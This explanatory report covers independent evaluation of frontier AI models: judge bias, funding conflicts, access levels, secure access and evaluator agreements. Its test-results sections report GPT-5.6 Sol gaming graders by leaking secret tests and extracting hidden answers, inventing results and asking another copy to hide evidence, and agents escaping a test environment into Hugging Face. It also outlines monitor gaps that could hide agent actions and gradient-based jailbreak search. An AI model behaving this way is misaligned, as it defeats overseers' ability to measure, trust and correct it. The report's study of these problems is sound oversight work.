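To measure this bias, researchers have to account for real differences in quality. If an AI judge gives answers from its own model family an average score of 8 and other answers an average of 7, its family's answers may be better. But if human experts rate both groups equally, the extra point is bias. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) turned this comparison into a statistical method and applied it to more than 5,000 answers rated by human experts and nine AI judges. Some judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored their own answers and those of other models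 in their family higher than the experts' ratings justified.

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested models as judges on mathematics, factual and coding questions with checkable answers. Stronger models favoured their own answers more, but much of that preference was justified because their answers were better. When a strong model answered wrongly, however, it was particularly likely to prefer its own answer. Models did this less when they reasoned at length before judging.

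Developers have since replaced most of these models, and both studies concerned ordinary questions rather than transcripts of misbehaviour. The second result is still a concern for safety testing. If training leaves a whole family of models with the same mistaken standard for acceptable behaviour, a judge from that family may miss the misbehaviour the test was meant to find.

A Petri run with a Claude judge carries the same risk of bias under Meridian Labs' ownership as it did under Anthropic's. Evaluators can reduce this risk by using judges from several developers and having people read a sample of the transcripts.

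### Sorting tests by who should build them

Thurnherr and colleagues propose deciding who should build each evaluation case by case. Their process first identifies which organisations are capable of building the evaluation, then which of those are suitable. It uses nine criteria, some about the risk and others about the method. They distinguish four ways of building an evaluation. The last column of the table gives illustrative examples.

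| Who builds it | Advantages | Disadvantages | Possible example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A government institute | Independence, security, access to classified information | Expensive, and does little to develop outside toolmakers | A test on engineered pathogens that uses classified data |
| An institute with hired experts | Specialist knowledge, fairly easy oversight | Expensive, and takes coordination | A virology test set written by university scientists |
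| A third party with a grant | Room for experiments and replication | Less quality control and public accountability | A new test of deception that runs on any model |
| The developer | Expertise, low cost | Conflict of interest, less oversight | A test that needs repeated work on one unreleased model |

Several circumstances can override the usual choice of who builds a test. If a danger is near and no adequate test exists, whoever can build one fastest should do so, even if they aren't the most independent. If both developers and third parties have incentives that conflict with preventing a serious risk, the government should play a larger part.

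Testing can require less secrecy than it seems to. A biology test, for example, doesn't need classified data to measure how well a model helps a scientist fix a failed laboratory procedure. A government institute with enough money can also build up expertise over time.

The hardest cases are serious risks that only the developer can build a test for. Some signs of deception, for example, may be visible only in a model's internals. Thurnherr and colleagues propose enabling more people to build these tests, for instance by letting outsiders work on the developer's premises or use a special research interface. Under their scheme, developers should not keep sole responsibility for a test permanently just because only they can build it now.

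They also suggest that governments accredit third parties, provide public tools and help arrange work between evaluators and developers. These measures would help new evaluators enter the market, but would not by themselves stop evaluators from competing to please their customers.

### Incentives to find something alarming

Evaluators can also gain from bad news. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that journalists, social media and company founders reward results about frightening new capabilities. Developers can benefit too, since a report that a model is dangerously good at hacking also advertises the model's skill. He thinks this draws attention away from propensities, meaning how likely a model is to misbehave in practice. A headline that a model "could" deceive its users attracts almost as much attention if the model does so 1% of the time as if it does so 50%.

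Leicht also points out that many evaluators share funders with organisations that lobby for laws requiring evaluations. Even if every finding is accurate, opponents can say that the lobbying groups are creating work for evaluators backed by the same funders. He proposes that evaluators become ordinary for-profit companies, less attached to a cause, which governments and civil society would hire.

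Leicht's proposal could reduce evaluators' incentive to cause alarm, but a for-profit evaluator depends even more on pleasing whoever pays it. The proposal works only if the payer is a government or another independent body. If developers become the main customers, evaluators will probably be biased toward leniency rather than alarm.

Leicht also complains that evaluators rarely recommend whether a developer should release a model, so developers release models despite worrying results and people get used to ignoring those results. He was writing when OpenAI's o1 was a current model, and safety concerns have since begun to interrupt development. *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, says that OpenAI had recently paused training of its most advanced models, according to a company spokesperson. But OpenAI made that decision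 itself, so Leicht's point about outside evaluators' limited influence still holds.

### Where evaluators get their money

Donations to independent evaluators have grown quickly. According to CNBC, METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. The figures are not strictly comparable, because donors may pay commitments over several years, but the change is still large. In its November 2025 progress report, METR (2025) sought about $5 million for each of its main lines of work in the following year.

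In the same month as the announcement, METR staff helped report on how OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR accepted no payment from OpenAI for this work. AVERI, a non-profit founded by OpenAI's former policy chief Miles Brundage, also took no compensation for its audit of Google DeepMind and refuses cash from frontier developers and their executives, according to MINT Research.

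Donations do not give an evaluator access to a model, however. METR lists its evaluations of GPT and Claude models as partnerships with the developers. Three of its evaluations from 2025 had no company involvement, and all three covered DeepSeek or Qwen models, whose weights anyone can download. Public funding does not give an evaluator access either. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a British government institute for testing.

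Personal ties can also matter. METR has disclosed that it shares a research centre with some developers' staff, and that some of its own people have close relationships with them. Some critics, including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, doubt that METR is independent, because it has links to people who work for Anthropic or have invested in it. By its own account, METR recently adopted a policy on conflicts of interest. A complete ban on such ties would probably exclude many qualified people. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that experts in such a small field are likely to have met during their careers.

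Private investors are also interested in companies that test AI models. Vals AI, a for-profit company that tests models on industry-specific tasks, announced a $40 million funding round in August and has grown from eight employees to about 30 this year. Its tests can help businesses choose a model, so it may be able to earn money from those businesses as well as from developers. Few businesses, however, would pay for a test of whether an unreleased model would sabotage safety research.

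### Accenture as evaluator and sales partner

On 18 September 2026, Anthropic appointed the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will look for faults in Anthropic's models and test their safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. That averages $200 million a year each, almost three times what METR raised in six months.

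Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic justified the payment by the urgency of the work, and no existing fund could have paid instead.

Accenture already had a larger commercial interest in Anthropic's success. According to Anthropic (2025), the two companies formed a joint business group in December 2025 to help other companies use Claude, and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on it. They also agreed to invest together in a centre for developing new Claude services. A damaging report on Claude could therefore hurt a product that thousands of the evaluator's colleagues help to sell. NPR found that the companies did not address this conflict in their press releases on the evaluation.

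On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter on embedded evaluators. They wrote that such organisations should not be owned or governed by frontier developers, have "other significant commercial business with them", or accept payment that depends on the findings, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Accenture's partnership with Anthropic seems clearly to break the condition on other business. The letter does not rule out all payment by developers, so Anthropic's direct funding would be acceptable if it didn't depend on the results.

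Accenture has some protection against dependence on a single developer. It announced a similar business partnership with OpenAI only days before the one with Anthropic, as Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) notes. The evaluation agreement is not exclusive, and Accenture will evaluate other developers' models, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. These arrangements give Accenture less reason to favour Anthropic over OpenAI, but also a reason to avoid upsetting either of them.

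Financial auditing shows why outsiders might want a rule without exceptions. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other services to the company. After Enron collapsed, American law barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting services to public companies they audit. Investors had no practical way to tell whether consulting fees had made a particular audit more lenient, and readers of an Accenture report on Claude would have the same difficulty.

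Tech Policy Press published a proposal for frontier developers to pay into a common AI Assessment Fund. Like the Gujarat scheme, the fund would break the direct link between the tested company and the tester's income, so an evaluator that criticised one developer would not lose its fee. But developers could still influence the result if they chose the evaluator. Anthropic and OpenAI currently choose their own evaluators, and experts raise this as a concern in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*.

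### How law can create demand and independence

A law that requires testing increases demand for testing tools. But Gujarat required plants to buy audits, and most violations still went unreported because the plants bought audits that let them pass. A law that requires AI evaluations therefore also needs rules on who may carry them out, who chooses the evaluators and who checks their work.

The proposed FRONTIER Act in the US Congress deals with the first of these questions. Under the bill, the government would license independent verification organisations to test whether developers meet safety criteria. Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it in July 2026. In an opinion article for Fortune (2026), Freedman and Gillian Hadfield argue that it would create a market for verification, attracting engineers, auditors and eventually insurers. Most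 experts in frontier safety now work for the developers, and Freedman and Hadfield expect a market to spread that expertise more widely.

Freedman's organisation, Fathom, helped draft the bill, so he is not a neutral judge of it. His argument is still plausible, since toolmakers can invest more confidently if they expect steady demand. A licence could also discourage leniency if the government is willing to withdraw it. But developers who could choose among licensed verifiers would still have a reason to look for the most lenient one. Random assignment, as in Gujarat, would remove that choice where enough qualified verifiers exist.

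California has moved faster than Congress. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. One sets up what CNBC reports as a "first-in-the-nation framework" for independent verification, and the other creates a state register of AI auditors. A register helps customers and officials find and identify auditors, but it doesn't create demand for audits by itself, and it can't make auditors independent unless registration comes with conflict-of-interest rules. Connecticut and Virginia have also taken steps towards independent verification.

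Anthropic supported both California bills in August, and OpenAI endorsed them on the day Newsom signed them. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote that the company would prefer a federal requirement. Experts told the Associated Press that the developers appear to be trying to set the terms of their own safety rules. Developers may support a rule because they want rivals to face the same costs, so their support does not show that the rule is weak. But lawmakers have good reason to examine the details that would suit developers most, especially the choice of verifier.

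At the federal level, developers have so far made only voluntary commitments. In an accord at the White House in September, Anthropic, OpenAI and four other technology companies agreed to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, but each company can decide what counts as independent.

The European Union's AI Act does not explicitly require audits of developers' evaluation procedures (Fortune, 2026). Developers of general-purpose models can use a code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. Those that sign the code commit to giving qualified independent evaluators adequate information, time and free access. The code allows exceptions, for instance if a model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if the developer searches for a qualified evaluator and can't find one.

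Free access would remove one of an evaluator's main costs, the bill for running the model, but not the cost of paying the specialists who write the questions and read the transcripts. The code makes an exception for developers that can't find an evaluator, so if too few groups can afford to do the work, a developer can follow the code without any outside test.

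## How much of a model must an outside toolmaker see?

How much an outside toolmaker must see depends on what the tool has to establish. An evaluator may need only the interface that customers use and one successful attempt to show that a model can help with a cyberattack, but needs to see much more to show that it can't, or that it doesn't behave better when it detects signs of a test. Before the embedded agreements of autumn 2026, outside evaluators mostly had a few weeks of access through an interface.

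### The case against black-box audits

Later proposals build on the argument of *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024). When it was published, developers of leading closed models gave outside auditors little more than black-box access, as far as the public knew.

A limited number of test conversations can reveal a fault but can't rule one out. Suppose a model gives dangerous help in one conversation out of 1,000. An evaluator who runs 1,000 test conversations has a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of seeing nothing wrong, and needs about 3,000 to reduce that chance to 5%. If customers hold a million such conversations, the fault will appear about 1,000 times. Faults triggered by an odd string of characters are even harder to find, because testers are unlikely to type it.

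With white-box access, software can search for strings that make the model fail. It uses the model's gradients to calculate how a small change in the input would alter the output, so it doesn't have to guess which changes to try. Casper and colleagues note that some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from this method. Researchers developed the attacks on an open model, whose weights anyone can download, and found that they also worked on the closed ones. This is good evidence for the method, but it also means that outsiders can get some of the benefit without the developer's help.

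*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) gives more weight to the advantages of black-box tests, which show how a system would behave in practice and work the same way whatever is inside the model. The paper treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when an auditor needs more.

Casper is also an author of the two 2026 proposals described below, and some of his co-authors work for evaluators that would benefit from deeper access. Much of the evidence for white-box methods comes from open models. The basic argument about rare faults still holds, but nobody has measured how many more faults white-box tools would find in a closed frontier model.

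### What each kind of access adds

A tool can use the public interface to test whether an ordinary customer can get harmful help from the product as sold. Internal documents aren't enough to determine this, because the result depends on how the model, its instructions and its safeguards work together. But limits on the number of queries may leave an evaluator with too few results for reliable statistics.

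Many products have filters, separate programs that block dangerous requests or answers. When the developer switches them off, a tool can test whether the model itself would refuse. If 2 of 100 attacks succeed with the filters on and 60 succeed with them off, the filters provide most of the protection, and an attacker who gets past them will probably succeed.

A helpful-only model has no refusal training, which makes it the most useful version for estimating how much help the model could give if every safeguard failed. The ordinary model may refuse to explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous, and that refusal can hide whether it is able to explain it.

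Raw reasoning text is what a model writes for itself before it answers. Customers often see only a summary of it, or nothing. The full text can help a tool tell whether a model failed a task because it lacked the ability or because it held back on purpose, though the text may leave out things that influenced the answer.

An evaluator with fine-tuning access can train the model further on chosen examples and use a tool to test how easily someone else could undo its safety training. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples removed nearly all of that training. This test matters most when the developer sells fine-tuning to customers or when someone might steal the weights.

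A tool with access to a model's internal computations can look for information that never appears in the output. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that may adjust its answers to a user's politics. A black-box tool can compare replies to conservative and liberal users, but it can't try every conversation. If a white-box tool finds no trace of the user's politics in the model's internals, that is stronger evidence that the model won't adjust its answers. Methods for reading internals are still imperfect, though, so the tool may miss a trace that is there.

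Even partial access to a model's internals saves work. In the earlier example, an evaluator needed thousands of conversations to find a fault that appears once in 1,000. If the fault is one particular short answer, the evaluator can find that answer's likelihood in a single query from the model's log-probabilities, which give the chance the model assigns to each possible next piece of text. This helps less when the model could phrase the dangerous answer in many ways.

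Training checkpoints are versions of the model saved during training. Evaluators can use a tool to compare them and find out when a behaviour appeared and whether a later round of safety training reduced it, which they can't learn from the finished model alone.

An evaluator can learn from internal documents and staff whether a developer followed its own rules. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which examined part of an Anthropic risk report, drew on five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. No test of the model could have supplied this material. The review also seems to have had some effect, since METR expected Anthropic to change the public report along the lines the review anticipated.

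### Three levels of access

The European Union's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the word precisely. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access, each including everything in the level before it. The second level includes grey-box access, a limited view of a model's internals.

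| | AL1: black-box | AL2: grey-box | AL3: white-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Interface, checkpoints, helpful-only versions, raw reasoning text, filters on or off | Fine-tuning, log-probabilities, control over how the model picks its words, the filters' responses | All internal computations, fine-tuning with the evaluator's own training goal, direct access to filters |
| Information | Topics in or left out of the training data, the model's instructions and tools, statements about internal tests, how well safeguards perform | How the developer ran its internal tests, settings of the deployed system | Detailed make-up of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts, thresholds at which filters act |
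| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suitable for | A minor update, or a model that poses low systemic risk | A significant jump in capabilities | A step change in capabilities, or a release that depends on the result |

They also consider AL3 suitable when privacy-preserving tools can reliably support white-box access.

Even AL1, the lowest access level, includes a helpful-only version of the model and its raw reasoning text, neither of which a customer with an ordinary account gets. Charnock and colleagues say AL1 leaves evaluators too little time to design new tests, yet its minimum is 20 days, the same as AL2's. The practical difference between the two levels is therefore what evaluators can do with the model.

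The three kinds of access also depend on each other. An evaluator with five days can make little use of a thousand pages of internal test results, while log-probabilities can save time by reducing the number of samples a test needs. But more information can't fully replace deeper access. Even an evaluator who had seen all the training data would find it hard to detect a hidden trigger from the model's outputs alone.

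Charnock and colleagues match AL1 to the code's "best practice", AL2 to its "state of the art" and AL3 to its "more innovative" methods, though they acknowledge that the code can be read in other ways. They also think developers could provide AL2 now, because existing technical and legal safeguards can handle most of the added security risk.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different scale, for how much confidence an audit justifies. Its four AI Assurance Levels apply to a company's safety and security practices as a whole. The costs are the paper's rough estimates, and the last column gives its January 2026 estimate of when each level could be ready.

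| Level | Access and duration | What the audit can detect | Cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Black-box access and selected documents, for weeks or a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests find, glaring gaps between policy and documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Grey-box access, internal records and staff interviews, for months | Negligence, selective reporting of good results | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
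| AAL-3, high | White-box access and continuous monitoring, for several years | Most concealment, large undisclosed training runs | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and short-notice inspections, continuously | Deliberate deception by a well-funded company | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They based their dates for the two highest levels on the assumption that large investments would start soon.

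The two scales don't match level by level. AAL-1 includes logits (the raw scores behind log-probabilities), which Charnock and colleagues count as more than black-box access. More importantly, an evaluator could have white-box access to one model and still know little about the company. A developer may have a well-protected public model and a riskier research version that its own staff use with fewer restrictions. An accurate, favourable report on the public model could then mislead readers about the research version.

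Deeper model access therefore helps a toolmaker most when the question is about the model itself. A better scanner of internal computations can't reveal an undisclosed training run. To find one, an auditor needs records of how the company used its computers and, at the highest level, a way to check that nobody altered them.

### What developers granted before November 2026

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, surveyed outside testing in November 2025 and again for its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. The table gives the deepest access and the longest period of access that any outside evaluator received before a model's release, where the surveys report them.

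| Developer | November 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5: pre-release version through an interface | Claude Opus 4.7: access included full reasoning text |
| OpenAI | GPT-5: helpful-only version and early checkpoints, 2 to 3 weeks | GPT-5.5: the same, with reasoning text for evaluators who needed it, 2 to 3 weeks |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro: filters off, 3 to 5 weeks | Gemini 3.1 Pro: filters off, 2 to 3 weeks |
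| Meta | Llama 4: no outside test mentioned | Muse Spark: helpful-only version, period not given |
| xAI | Grok 4: helpful-only version, more than 5 weeks | Grok 4.1: not specified |
| Z.ai | GLM-4.6: helpful-only version without query limits, period not given | GLM 5: no outside test commissioned |
| DeepSeek and Alibaba | None mentioned | None mentioned |

Access changed unevenly across companies. Meta had no reported outside testing at first but later gave testers a helpful-only version, while Google's longest access period became shorter and Z.ai commissioned no outside test of its newer model. Many entries rely on the companies' own answers. For example, xAI claimed the longest access period in 2025 but did not name its evaluators, so outsiders could not check the claim with them.

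OpenAI gave evaluators its helpful-only model, but for just two to three weeks, less than the 20 business days (four weeks) in AL1. Charnock and colleagues report that two evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had less than a week, and they found no developer that had given evaluators more than 20 business days. xAI's answer of more than five weeks would be an exception if correct.

Governments seem to get the deepest access. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI showed UK AISI prototype safeguards, the design of its monitoring system and the monitoring models' reasoning text. An evaluator with that information can look for requests that fall just outside the monitor's rules. An independent toolmaker would need the same information to build an equally good test of the safeguards, but developers have an obvious reason to share it with as few people as possible.

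Timing affects what a test can prevent. OpenAI's outside tests of GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 ended after the models were in broad use inside the company. A finding could still have changed the public release, but would have come too late to prevent harm from internal use. Meta completed the outside tests of Muse Spark before broad internal use.

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw reasoning text, and described how they used and monitored AI internally. This let METR examine whether AI agents inside these companies might start running without anyone's knowledge, which testing a public model can't reveal. The access was not secure, because each company could withdraw without public notice until it approved the use of its information.

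White-box access remained the main gap. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no case in which outside evaluators had tried it on a closed model. Toolmakers that study model internals could develop their methods on open models but couldn't assume those methods would work on Claude or GPT.

### METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol

A June 2026 test shows how much an evaluator can do with good access. OpenAI gave METR (2026) the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual safeguards. METR also received the raw reasoning text, a guide to setting up OpenAI's coding software, information about incidents inside OpenAI and updated answers to a risk questionnaire.

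METR wanted to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In some attempts, it hid code in a trial submission to reveal information about the secret tests that would grade its work. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

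The estimate depended on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

A small example explains the spread. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 30 hours, and it succeeds honestly in three, fails honestly in three and cheats in four. If cheating counts as failure, the success rate is 30%, so the time horizon is below 30 hours. If it counts as success, the rate is 70% and the horizon is above 30 hours. If the evaluator excludes the cheating, three of the remaining six attempts succeed and the horizon is exactly 30 hours.

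Excluding the cheating left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The upper end of the resulting interval was 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

More access to the model would not have solved this problem, which comes from faults or limits in the tool that its maker has to fix. The logs can show that the model cheated, but not whether it would have solved the task if cheating had been impossible. To find that out, METR would need tasks without the loopholes, and more long tasks. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

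METR still concluded that the model would not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety rules. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well be right, but it relied partly on the developer's own measurements where the independent one had failed.

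The access was more useful for learning about the model's behaviour. OpenAI's incident reports included cases where the model tried to have another copy of itself hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR also saw the model reason about the test environment. R&D World reported that OpenAI acknowledges cheating and invented research results in its safety document for the model, so the behaviour was not confined to METR's tasks.

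METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and shared such incidents, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour too. But it warned that a future model with fewer visible faults might only have become better at hiding them. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* cites a related finding by Apollo Research, which also tested the model early, that GPT-5.6 Sol said far less often than GPT-5.5 did that it was in a test. It may have noticed tests less often, or noticed them without saying so. Evaluators can't tell which from the reasoning text alone, so this is a strong practical case for tools that read a model's internals.

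METR said that an ordinary pre-release test can't establish whether a model has learned to evade a developer's monitoring. An evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems as well as the model. METR also noted that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information, but reported no changes to its own conclusions.

### Why developers limit access

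The most serious fear is that someone will steal the weights, because a thief could run the model without its safeguards and without paying the developer. Keeping the weights on the developer's computers doesn't fully remove this danger. If an evaluator learns that a number inside the model was 3 before it was multiplied by a weight and 6 afterward, the weight must be 2. Repeating this for enough connections could reconstruct part of the model. Casper and colleagues note that sharing a small set of weights can therefore be harmless, while sharing other internal information can reveal the weights.

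Developers also want to protect trade secrets, and log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and design. An evaluator who works for several developers might unintentionally carry ideas from one to another. Developers already face this risk because they regularly hire researchers from each other, and Casper and colleagues think employees may pose a greater risk than auditors. The evaluator also needs good security, because a list of successful jailbreaks or a helpful-only model would be useful to a criminal who got hold of it.

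Outside tests also take up the time of the developer's employees, who have to set up accounts, answer questions and supervise visitors, often in the weeks before a launch. A longer test can delay the release, and if the developer keeps changing the model, the evaluator may end up testing a version that nobody will use. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers appoint one person to coordinate the work and that both sides use standard terms instead of negotiating each time.

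### Ways to give deeper access securely

#### Secured interfaces

A developer can let evaluators run white-box tools through an interface while keeping the weights on its own computers. The evaluator sends a program and receives its results. In one proposed version, the toolmaker develops the program with full access to a mock model and mock data, then submits it to run on the real model. The toolmaker could then adapt its software without a copy of the real model. It is difficult to decide which results the interface may return, because an interface flexible enough for new research may also leak enough information to reconstruct parts of the model.

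#### On-site rooms

Evaluators can also work at the developer's premises on computers the developer monitors. This allows more flexible research than access through an interface does, and other fields already accept the burden of such arrangements. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, employs more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities. When companies consider a merger, they often use "clean teams", people who may see confidential information but take no part in decisions where they could misuse it. AI developers could also give evaluators temporary accounts and log every file they open.

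On-site work protects the developer better than the evaluator. If the evaluation tool runs on the developer's computers, the developer may be able to see its code.

#### Privacy-preserving computation

A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer chip that can run a program without letting the computer's operator read its data. The developer can supply the model and the evaluator can supply the test to run inside the enclave, and each learns only the agreed result. OpenMined, which makes software for this purpose, tried the method with Anthropic and UK AISI on Nvidia's H100 chips. According to Brundage and colleagues, the trials covered only small systems that were not in commercial use. Cryptographic methods that let a company prove a fact about its model without revealing the model are still too slow for large computations.

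Interfaces and on-site rooms are therefore more practical for now. Neither requires a technical breakthrough, although white-box interfaces need further development. Existing security problems explain why a developer would refuse to hand over its weights, but not why it would refuse to give an evaluator log-probabilities or a few more weeks of access.

### Safe harbour for researchers without an agreement

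Most researchers have no agreement with a developer and test its models through an ordinary account. Their work can look like an attack, because both involve trying to make the model do what its developer forbids. A safe harbour is a developer's promise not to sue or suspend people who test in good faith and follow set rules. It makes researchers' existing access less risky to use, but doesn't give them deeper access.

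Brundage and colleagues recommend that developers and lawmakers introduce such protection for researchers and auditors who follow established practices. They want it to be narrow enough that it doesn't excuse people who cause harm through careless testing.

Among the programmes in the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 survey, only Meta's entry mentions a safe harbour. It is part of Meta's bug bounty, which pays people who report faults, and it protects only those who act in good faith and follow all the programme's terms. According to the survey's summary, Meta's bounties cover catastrophic risks, but according to its detailed entry for Meta AI, they cover only privacy and security problems, such as extracting training data. A researcher who tests whether the model would help with a biological weapon may therefore have no protection.

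The survey describes other developers' rewards and confidentiality rules but not a safe harbour, which does not prove that their terms lack one:

- Anthropic runs a private programme that pays up to $35,000 for a new jailbreak that works on many harmful requests. Participants must sign a confidentiality agreement.
- OpenAI offered $25,000 for a jailbreak that defeated all five of its biology questions. The programme ran from April to June 2026, required an invitation or application and kept the findings confidential.
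- Google's programme is open to almost anyone and pays up to $20,000. Researchers decide when to publish but should warn Google first.
- xAI pays for ordinary security faults and excludes the model's behaviour.

The survey found no public programme at DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba or Mistral.

A bounty can't replace a safe harbour, because the developer decides which faults it will pay for and often who may take part. An independent toolmaker also needs to publish its method so that others can check and use it. A confidentiality agreement can prevent that even when the developer welcomes the test.

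## What terms do developers and outside evaluators agree on?

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI let outside evaluators work inside their offices on very different terms. Anthropic gave six METR researchers nearly the same access as its own risk staff. OpenAI gave four organisations access to particular models and records for particular questions, and it decides whether they get more. Both companies agreed that evaluators could publish unwelcome conclusions, but kept the right to remove some of the evidence.

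### From the Hugging Face incident to the White House accord

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate on its premises. Two came from METR and one, Ryan Greenblatt, came from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems that may be untrustworthy. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they were first given two days, and two further invitations brought the total to six. Together, the three had at most 18 working days.

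The researchers had more material than they could read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents. They acknowledged in their report that the agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Greenblatt wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand, and often lacked key details. To solve this problem, the researchers needed more time or better tools for analysing transcripts, rather than more access.

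METR and Redwood also each sent a researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August to look for weaknesses in the system that monitors its agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. They had an escort and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitor. OpenAI says it has fixed every fault that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes.

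OpenAI received a 61-page report on this work, while the public got a broad summary in October. METR and Redwood had agreed that OpenAI could redact sensitive information and that they could not independently disclose what it had redacted. Readers of the summary therefore can't tell whether it omits anything important. Two people found several faults in three weeks, which is good evidence that inside access helps evaluators find them, but OpenAI learned far more from the exercise than anyone outside did.

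UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay in September that proposed bringing outside evaluators into AI companies. Anthropic committed to doing so. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would too, and that evaluators would have "employee-like access" to its internal systems, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

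Later that month, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, considers Altman's pledge a much stronger commitment than the accord. A company could meet the accord's terms with a narrow assessment, without giving any outsider the access an employee has.

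The companies and the evaluators still had to agree on details. In October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. They also worried that evaluators' staff could take what they learned to a rival. This conflict is hard to avoid because the same fact can matter for both safety and competition. For example, how a developer rewards a model during training may be both a valuable secret and the best explanation of why the model learned to cheat.

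On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow evaluators to interview staff privately, publish promptly, and disclose redactions and limits on access. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that by then Anthropic had become more open in the negotiations.

### METR inside Anthropic

The next day, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. Its six members have company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. Customer data, legally privileged information and details of the models' architecture are off limits.

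METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, so it can examine whether the company follows its own safety rules as well as how its models behave. METR's earlier reviews of Anthropic's risk reports relied heavily on documents and answers that Anthropic supplied. A researcher inside the company can also find documents that Anthropic did not think to send.

The ban on architectural details probably doesn't hinder METR much when it studies incidents or practices. It would be a bigger obstacle for a toolmaker like Goodfire, whose software has to locate particular computations inside the network.

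Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories that the two sides defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. Reuters' account of the arrangement does not include an end date.

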